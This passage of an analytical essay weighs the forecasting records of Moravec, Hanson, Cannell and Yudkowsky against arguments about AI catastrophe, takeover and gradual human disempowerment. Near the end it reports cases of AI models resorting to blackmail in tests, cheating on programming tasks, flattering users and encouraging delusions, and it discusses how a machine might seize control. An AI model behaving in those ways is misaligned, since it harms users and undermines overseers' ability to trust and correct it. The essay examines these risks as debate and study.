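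He prefers to measure progress by the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people. This measure supports his case better, because AI has replaced few workers so far. But in his own model, employers switch only once machines become cheaper than people, so the share can rise late and suddenly. A low share today therefore doesn't show that the change is centuries away.

Hanson's scepticism about the business value of AI has fared worse. His December 2016 article *This AI boom will also bust* compared AI to an innovation in pipes, which is worth much more if it improves every kind of pipe than if it improves only the largest. The title gives no deadline, so a crash in 2027 would make it literally true, but anyone who stayed out of the industry because of it would have missed ten years of growth.

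He also bet that the GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion in customer revenue before 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020), and the site settled the question against him. The wording of the terms is the site's, not Hanson's, but the margin was wide enough that small differences in wording don't matter. OpenAI had reached $10 billion in revenue by June 2025, according to Paoli's *Mark Cuban says OpenAI ‘earned every penny’ of the $10 billion* (2025).

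### Why AI came to sound human

Cannell says he predicted that AI would be humanlike. Yudkowsky had expected it to lack people's habitual errors of judgement, and Cannell replies that existing systems reproduce those errors because developers train them on human thoughts ("humans in produces humans out"). Like Moravec, Cannell uses the brain's computing power to estimate what machines need. But learning from what people write is very different from copying how their brains work, so Moravec's whole approach should not be credited with predicting humanlike AI.

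Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. A true emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not. They call the diary model a simulation because it matches the person's output without reproducing the brain processes behind it.

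Neural networks borrow from the brain the general idea that many simple units can learn by adjusting the connections between them. Cannell counts this as a success for brain-inspired design, one that Good partly anticipated in the 1960s. But engineers did not get the transformer by tracing the wiring of a brain, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) calls modern AI designs fundamentally different from emulations. A transformer can learn to play Go or predict the weather, and it sounds like a person only if its developers train it on what people say.

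Moravec expected machines to become humanlike for another reason. In his scheme, robots come to resemble animals, and finally people, because they face similar problems with similar computing power. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec 1994) drew a loose parallel with evolution, comparing the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. He thought faster computers would make reptile-like robots possible within the decade and robots that learn like mammals possible over the next half century. By 2000 he had moved the reptile stage to about 2010. He did expect later robots to learn by imitation, which goes some way towards learning from people.

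Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power can be good even though this account of how machines would become humanlike was wrong. Cannell's explanation is more accurate, and Hanson's 1994 essay contains a version of half of it. Hanson saw that people might build a capable machine by copying something human without understanding it. He thought they would have to copy the brain, but so far they have got much further by copying its output.

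## Whether a better record counts against catastrophe

Cannell, who argued that hardware limits make a sudden jump unlikely, has also used the forecasters' records to argue that Yudkowsky's prediction of human extinction is improbable. He made the argument in April 2023 in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. It runs as follows:

1. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to see that the prediction was right. People therefore have to judge the theory behind it by its other predictions.
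2. Rival theories, including Cannell's own, Moravec's and Hanson's, have already made much better predictions.
3. The theory that predicts extinction therefore has a "low posterior probability", meaning a low probability once we take the evidence into account.

In the discussion below his post, Cannell put the chance of doom at perhaps 5 to 10 per cent and agreed that AI is the greatest risk people face. In the post itself, he argued against one scenario, in which a machine slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code, becomes vastly more intelligent within days or hours, and kills everyone.

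### How the evidence changes the odds

Inferring a lower probability of catastrophe from better predictions uses Bayes' rule. The rule updates the odds of one theory against another by multiplying them by how much more likely the evidence was under the first theory than under the second.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are only two theories. On the sudden theory, machines become vastly more intelligent within days and everyone dies. On the gradual theory, they improve over many years as computing gets cheaper, and people survive. Someone starts by giving each theory a 50 per cent chance. AI then improves steadily for fifteen years without a jump. If this outcome had an 80 per cent chance under the gradual theory and a 20 per cent chance under the sudden theory, the odds move from 1:1 to 4:1 in favour of the gradual theory, and the chance of extinction falls from 50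 to 20 per cent.

This supports Cannell, but only because the example associates gradual progress with survival. Someone could accept Moravec's timing and still expect machines to destroy humanity once they can. That person would also have expected fifteen years of steady progress, so seeing it gives them no reason to change their mind. Each case in the table starts with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the cases differ only in how much of that chance comes from gradual routes.

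| Part of the 50% that comes from gradual routes | Chance of catastrophe before the evidence | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% |
| Half | 50% | 38% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, a sudden catastrophe and a gradual one each start at 25 per cent, and gradual progress with survival starts at 50. Multiplying these by 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 gives 5, 20 and 40. Catastrophe now accounts for 25 parts out of 65, or 38 per cent. In the last row, the chance of catastrophe would stay the same even if Moravec were right about everything he forecast.

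Cannell's argument is therefore strong against fears that depend on a sudden jump, as Yudkowsky's did in 2008. It has no effect on Cannell's own estimate of a 5 to 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if most of that risk comes from slower routes.

How much the evidence counts against the sudden theory also depends on when the theory predicts the jump. Cannell writes in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that every year without a jump is further evidence against the theory. If the theory gives the jump a 5 per cent chance each year, ten years without one lower the theory's probability from 50 to about 37 per cent. But if the jump can start only once machines do most AI research by themselves, the theory predicts no jump before then, and the years without one barely lower its probability.

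### What people could observe

Cannell is right that nobody could confirm extinction, but people could observe that it had not happened. A person who survives twenty rounds of Russian roulette, spinning the cylinder each time, should suspect that the gun is empty, because the chance of surviving that long with one bullet is under 3 per cent. This holds even though they could not have observed the other result. Similarly, if machines far more capable than people existed for decades and people were still thriving, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's theory.

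That evidence would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build the machines. A failed attempt by a machine to seize control, or the discovery that one was preparing to try, would be more useful because people would be left to report it. Such evidence tests the theory better than forecasts of chip prices do, because it concerns the disputed part of the theory.

### Whether both sides made predictions in advance

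In a footnote, Cannell credits Moravec and Hanson with predicting smooth progress towards brain-like AI, driven by growing computing power. Moravec deserves this credit on hardware, though he expected engineers to design the modules of a mind by hand. Hanson deserves it less, because he expected people to copy brains and now puts human-level AI centuries away. He predicted the development of the AI industry better than Yudkowsky did, but his date for human-level machines may prove much less accurate than Yudkowsky's.

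Cannell's own record is harder to check. He has repeatedly said that he predicted the success of large neural networks well in advance, but one otherwise sympathetic reader wanted to see specific old predictions before accepting the claim. He is also grading his own predictions, as Kurzweil did.

One claim in the 2023 post is precise enough to test. Cannell expected human-level AI to require about as much training computation as GPT-4, which he thought had taken perhaps 10^25 operations. Developers have since trained single models with more than ten times as much computation without reaching human level. A tenfold error is small for such an uncertain quantity, and his second post gave a range that reached 10^26. But his estimate was too low, as were Moravec's in the 1970s.

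Cannell had also written that Moore's law was close to its end. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offered him $1,000 at even odds that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling at least every three years for six years. Cannell said he might accept once they had settled the definitions, but they never made the bet. He later explained that he had meant the number of transistors on a chip, and that he expected the price of computing to keep falling for a while. Epoch AI's figures since 2023 imply a doubling about every 21 months, so if they had bet, Habryka would be well ahead with nearly two and a half years to go.

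Yudkowsky has made fewer forecasts that can be checked. The early dates he predicted were wrong, and Cannell accepts that since 2008 he has been careful about making claims that events could disprove. Cannell therefore infers some of Yudkowsky's predictions from his conduct. MIRI hired people trained in mathematics and philosophy and paid little attention to neural networks, and Cannell treats this as a bet against neural networks. A reader replied that MIRI was trying to work out what a safe AI would be like, however it was built. Cannell largely agreed, and added that it had been reasonable for at least one team to try this. The hiring is therefore poor evidence that Yudkowsky made a failed forecast.

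Someone who makes few predictions cannot claim credit for good ones, but a lack of predictions is different from a series of wrong ones. The importance of the record also depends on what people use it for. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel mentions the possible reply that Yudkowsky influences people through his arguments, not his personal beliefs. A reader who can follow an argument does not need to know how often its author has been wrong. The record matters more for claims the reader must take on trust, such as Yudkowsky's judgement that the arguments justify near certainty of catastrophe.

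### From forecasts of progress to the aims of machines

Good forecasts of computing do not by themselves tell us what a powerful machine will try to do. Moravec could be right about the price of a trillion operations a second even if every machine that could perform them wanted to kill us. Cannell needs something to connect the two subjects, and he finds it in four assumptions that he attributes to Yudkowsky:

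- The brain is inefficient as hardware.
- The brain's "software" is a mess that a good designer could greatly improve.
- Engineers have enormous room to improve on both, especially by building machines atom by atom.
- Possible minds differ so widely that an AI's aims would almost certainly be alien to ours.

Cannell argues that a self-improving machine has little room to improve quickly if the brain is already efficient, and that extinction is not the default outcome if AI minds resemble human ones. This argument is better than comparing scores because it explains why a failed prediction about brains or neural networks would make extinction less likely. Habryka objected that Yudkowsky does not need the first three assumptions Cannell attributes to him. Machines could also surpass people by running faster or by using far more hardware.

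The assumption about alien minds is the most relevant to machines' goals. Cannell compares training a language model to distillation, in which engineers train one neural network to reproduce another's outputs. He expected AI to be humanlike because people's writing is an output of their brains, so a model trained on it becomes a partial copy of human minds.

A commenter offered evidence for this from his work with language models that predicted the output of a Python interpreter, a program that runs computer code. Nearly all the examples of such output in the training data would have come from real interpreters, which do not make careless mistakes. Yet when the models went wrong, they usually did so as an inattentive person would, for example by losing track of the pieces in a long chess game. The models seemed to have some human habits even when imitating a machine. The commenter also noted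 that a few strange words could make models fail in ways no person would.

Another reader objected that copying people's mistakes does not require thinking as people do. An actor can play a drunk convincingly while sober. Likewise, a model that can explain kindness perfectly may not tend to be kind when its instructions conflict with kindness. Cannell says AI is dangerous "for we are dangerous", and claims only that his argument defeats the presumption that AI will be hostile, not that it shows AI will be friendly.

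A similar dispute concerned how capable machines could become. One reader asked why a machine could not improve by as much as Einstein surpassed the average person, apparently without a larger brain. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates differences in ability, because the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. He added that none of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived seems to have been ten times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, so human brains may have a ceiling.

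That is decent evidence about brains of human size, but a machine need not stay at that size. Another commenter asked why an argument against machines leaping past people would not also have ruled out people leaping past chimpanzees and other animals. Cannell answers in his second post that language let human brains pool their knowledge, and that this change can happen only once. Even if he is right, machines start with that shared knowledge and can copy a skill from one to another in seconds.

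### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

The most technical part of the exchange was about energy. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the physical limit at its temperature. This limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the least energy a computer must turn into heat to erase one bit of information. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that engineers could build a far more efficient mind.

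Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10^-13 joules per operation. A brain a million times more efficient would use only 10^-19 joules per operation. That is about thirty times Landauer's minimum for a single bit, but each operation involves reading a stored value, multiplying by it and writing the result. Cannell concludes that no conventional computer could do this reliably with so little energy, so an AI could not quickly find a millionfold gain in hardware efficiency.

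Other people then checked his physics in a small contest with prizes of $150. It attracted more than a hundred technical comments, according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). Ege Erdil, one of the four winners, suggested comparing Cannell's minimum for the energy needed to send data along a wire with the figure for a real cable. Another contestant calculated that figure for 100 metres of coaxial cable. In theory, the cable would need about 0.05 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit per millimetre, while Cannell's minimum was about 10. If the calculation is right, an ordinary cable can carry data using about a two-hundredth of the energy that Cannell gave as the physical minimum.

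The organiser had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view but became "much more skeptical" and thought Cannell's model of wires was probably invalid. He called himself a layman, and he still found many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers sensible. The contestant with the cable also accepted that real processors use 10 to 100 femtojoules. He attributed this to engineering constraints, which can take many years to overcome even when no law of physics prevents it.

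Several critics thought the outcome hardly mattered. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) argued that an AI could use a thousand times as much power as a brain and still be cheap to run. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the machine would use 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Most workers in rich countries earn more than that.

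Habryka made the more general objection that a machine can be larger than a brain. Even if nobody can improve on the brain's efficiency, a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory" and use it to defeat us. The size of the birth canal and the energy available from food limit human brains, but a data centre can have its own power station.

Cannell agreed that energy would not hold back the first human-level machines, but said it would limit anything much more powerful. By his figures for 2023, a typical power station could supply about a million AI chips, but a data centre of that size would cost more than $100 billion, and he estimated that Nvidia made fewer than 100,000 of its best chips a year. He doubted that even 100,000 copies of the AI such a centre could train would easily overpower humanity.

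The obstacle he described has since mostly disappeared. The AI chips bought in the last quarter of 2025 had a combined peak speed equal to that of about five million H100s, and several companies now invest more than $100 billion a year. This growth took years and involved much of the world's chip industry, which supports Cannell's view that no machine could do it in a weekend. But it also supports Habryka's view that the brain's efficiency doesn't limit how powerful machines eventually become.

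They also disagreed about how much thinking it would take to defeat humanity. Cannell assumed that the machine would need the equivalent of 10 billion human brains. At ten chips and ten kilowatts per brain, that comes to 100 billion chips and 100 terawatts, about five times humanity's total rate of energy use. Habryka thought 10 million brains would be enough, and probably far fewer, because a single machine would not waste effort on coordination as people do. On Cannell's figures, 10 million brains would need 100 million chips, twenty times as many as were bought in that quarter of 2025. Cannell then conceded that taking over the world would probably require less intelligence than his scenario assumed. The number of brains needed matters much more than anything about wires, and neither man had a way to measure it.

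### What the other futures offer people

Moravec, Hanson and Cannell reject or ignore the sudden catastrophe, but none of them expects people to stay in charge indefinitely.

| Writer | How machines gain the advantage | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | One machine rapidly improves itself | It kills them |
| Moravec | Robot industries outgrow human ones over decades | They live on taxes from robot industries, join the machines or die out |
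| Hanson | Cheap machine workers push wages down | Owners of capital prosper, and others depend on them |
| Cannell | AI slowly outcompetes people | They lose the best-paid jobs, and may die out |

In his book *Robot*, Moravec wrote that biological species almost never survive meeting superior competitors. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals spread south and wiped out most of the marsupials there. He thought robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, and humanity would be "squeezed out of existence".

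He expected governments to postpone this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robot industries to support everyone and by requiring robots to be nice. In the longer run he was content for machines to take over, because he considered them humanity's children, as the title *Mind Children* suggests, and thought that people could join them by moving their minds into computers. His optimism therefore comes from his values, and someone who wants their grandchildren to live and have children of their own could accept all his forecasts and still call the result a catastrophe.

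In Hanson's future, machines drive wages down to what it costs to run them, but people who own capital become very rich. Humans could live comfortably if they kept their property, but even owners' share of the world's wealth could shrink if they spent too much of their income. If a family's wealth grew five percentage points a year more slowly than the economy, its share would halve every fourteen years. In Moravec's scenario, machines bid up the price of land and energy, so whether the family could afford somewhere to live would depend on that share.

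Cannell's outlook is closer to Moravec's. He thinks that machines will take most of the better-paid intellectual work while people remain useful as efficient, general-purpose robots, so even a hostile AI would have reason to keep us alive. One commenter wrote that he did not want to end his days as an AI's robot. Cannell tells his readers that they will probably die when they can no longer afford the technology keeping them alive. If AI does cause extinction, he expects it to happen through slow economic competition, because machines do not age and can wait.

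In the futures that Hanson, Moravec and Cannell describe, no single machine suddenly kills everyone. Whether those futures are still catastrophes depends on what the word means. If it means that every human dies, Hanson's future avoids it, but Moravec's and Cannell's might not. If it means that people permanently lose control of their future, all three could qualify. If it means that nothing of value survives, Moravec would say his future is the opposite of a catastrophe, and no record of accurate forecasts could show that he is right.

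### Hanson's reasons for calm

In a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson addressed why machines would leave people alive and let them keep their property. He argued that people should worry less about what machines want and more about whether machines keep to laws that both sides accept. In his view, we already live alongside strangers whose aims differ from ours because they get most of what they want through trade, and we could live just as well alongside machines that trade peacefully, even if they shared none of our values.

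He also expects machines to need contracts and property rights to deal with each other, so stealing from people would weaken rules that the machines depend on. In *The Age of Em*, he compares people to retirees. Younger workers do not usually rob retirees, even though retirees no longer work and could not defend their savings by force. He has proposed insurance for people who own nothing, which would pay out if robots took most jobs.

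Hanson's other reason is that every generation has had to accept descendants with different values. A farmer from the year 1000 would find much of modern life shocking, but few of us think the changes since then should have been prevented for his sake. Hanson thinks of machines as our descendants too, and expects their values to drift from ours as our grandchildren's would.

The comparison with retirees is weaker than it appears, because retirees can vote and have children among the workers, and most workers expect to retire themselves. None of this has to hold between people and machines. Stronger groups have also often enforced property law strictly among themselves while taking land from outsiders, as European settlers did in the Americas. Hanson's argument works best if power stays spread among many machines and firms that deal with people, and if change is slow enough for the laws to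 keep up. In his growth model the economy doubles every 18 months, which would leave legislators little time.

### Catastrophe without a sudden jump

Later writers used models like Hanson's to describe dangers that need no intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for warning about a single dominant machine, but a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* examines a world with many competing machine minds. He drew on Hanson's work on emulations and compared people to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, because tractors and cars did their work more cheaply. Unlike horses, people can own capital, so they might live well on a small part of an enormous economy.

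Bostrom was much less confident than Hanson that such a world would be good. If owners can copy and delete machine minds freely, competition favours the minds that work hardest for the least in return, whether or not they enjoy their lives. It might even favour minds that are not conscious. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced civilisation with nobody in it to benefit, which he called "a Disneyland without children". He also thought that one power might still take control later, even in a world that began with many competing machines.

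In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control even if AI improves slowly and no machine ever plans to seize power. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things, and that incentive weakens as AI takes over these roles. A government that gets most of its revenue from machines has less reason to listen to voters, much as some governments with large oil revenues have had little need for their citizens' consent.

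Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area would worsen losses in the others. Companies that no longer need workers would have more money to lobby governments, and governments that no longer need taxpayers would have less reason to restrain companies. Each step could be legal and profitable. People might end up unable to get what they need to live, which is close to what Moravec described.

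In the earlier example's terms, this is a gradual route to catastrophe, so steady progress does not count against it. Evidence that rules out a sudden jump makes this danger more likely, because the probability previously assigned to the jump moves to the remaining possibilities. In the middle row of the table, gradual catastrophe rises from 25 to 31 per cent even though the total risk falls.

The argument is also conditional, like most of Hanson's. It holds only if machines can replace people in most roles, and so far they have replaced few workers. Voters could also see this coming and protect themselves, for example by taking public ownership of part of the machine economy while they still have the power to insist on it.

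### The 2025 dispute over falsifiability

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a broader version of Cannell's complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. Erdil had earlier helped to find the flaw in Cannell's physics.

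Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes predictions only about future superintelligent machines and none that anyone can test on existing ones. Yudkowsky and Soares discount current models' good behaviour, arguing that developers trained them to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss anyone's good behaviour the same way. In their example, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

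The cookie example relies on what we know about colleagues. Millions of people have brought food to work, poisonings are extremely rare, and we understand why people like to share. We have no such history for machines more intelligent than people, so it would be wrong to be confident that they are secretly hostile, and it is hard to be confident that they will continue to behave well once they have much more power.

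Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix. Their examples include models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on programming tasks, flattered users, praised Hitler or encouraged delusions. They take these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are familiar human faults, which fits the view that AI behaves like the people who wrote its training data. The examples date from 2025 or earlier, so they do not cover the more capable agents of 2026.

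On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of Barnett and colleagues called the book's evidence fairly weak but still meaningful, and thought that driving people to suicide was at least somewhat alien. Another replied that a machine with dangerous human motives would be a separate problem from the book's, and that anyone worried about it should argue for it separately. That is fair, but the problem would still be serious, because a human tyrant with a superhuman intellect and no need for sleep would be frightening.

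Much of the forum discussion was about money. The first commenter distrusted the essay because Mechanize stands to profit from faster automation. Others pointed out that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year. Barnett answered that he had held his views publicly for years before starting the company. Yudkowsky answered that he had received a separate gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. Both sides have a financial interest, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but doesn't show which side is right.

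Whether the theory is unfalsifiable depends on what it is compared with. Yudkowsky and Barnett would both expect weak machines not to overthrow anyone, so several years in which none do would not distinguish their views. Similarly, if two engineers agree that a new dam will hold through the dry season, but one thinks the first flood will destroy it, a dry summer can't settle their disagreement. But an engineer who is almost certain that the dam will burst should be able to point to a crack. Barnett and colleagues are right that near certainty requires this kind of evidence, and the book's mixed list of misbehaviour does not come close to providing it.

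Barnett and colleagues also attack the theory directly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which selected people for having children and produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution could only select genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest. The child will very probably grow up to condemn it too.

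This is a good reason to expect trained behaviour to be more predictable than evolved behaviour, but it doesn't establish which motive produces the behaviour. One employee may work hard because she enjoys the job and another because he wants a promotion, and their manager may see no difference until the promotions stop. Training can likewise reward behaviour very precisely without distinguishing between the motives behind it.

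Their last argument is the one to which Moravec's and Hanson's records are most relevant. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people will get only one try, because a machine that can defeat everyone must be safe the first time it has the chance. Barnett and colleagues reply that machines will pass through many intermediate levels of power. Microsoft is at such a level, since it is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to conquer the world. Machines at that level could cause trouble that people would notice and correct, as OpenAI corrected faults in its models between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

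If progress is gradual, as Moravec and Hanson expected, people get more chances to find mistakes, which lowers the risk. But there would still come a time when machines could defeat people if they tried. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the machines to enslaved dragons, which will one day be large enough to kill their owners, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing slowly would make them safer.

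Slow progress in AI would help only if companies used the time to learn how their models behave and were willing to stop developing them if they learned something alarming. Companies have a strong reason to correct a model that insults customers, because customers leave, but much less reason to correct one that is obedient and profitable while it gradually makes its customers unnecessary.
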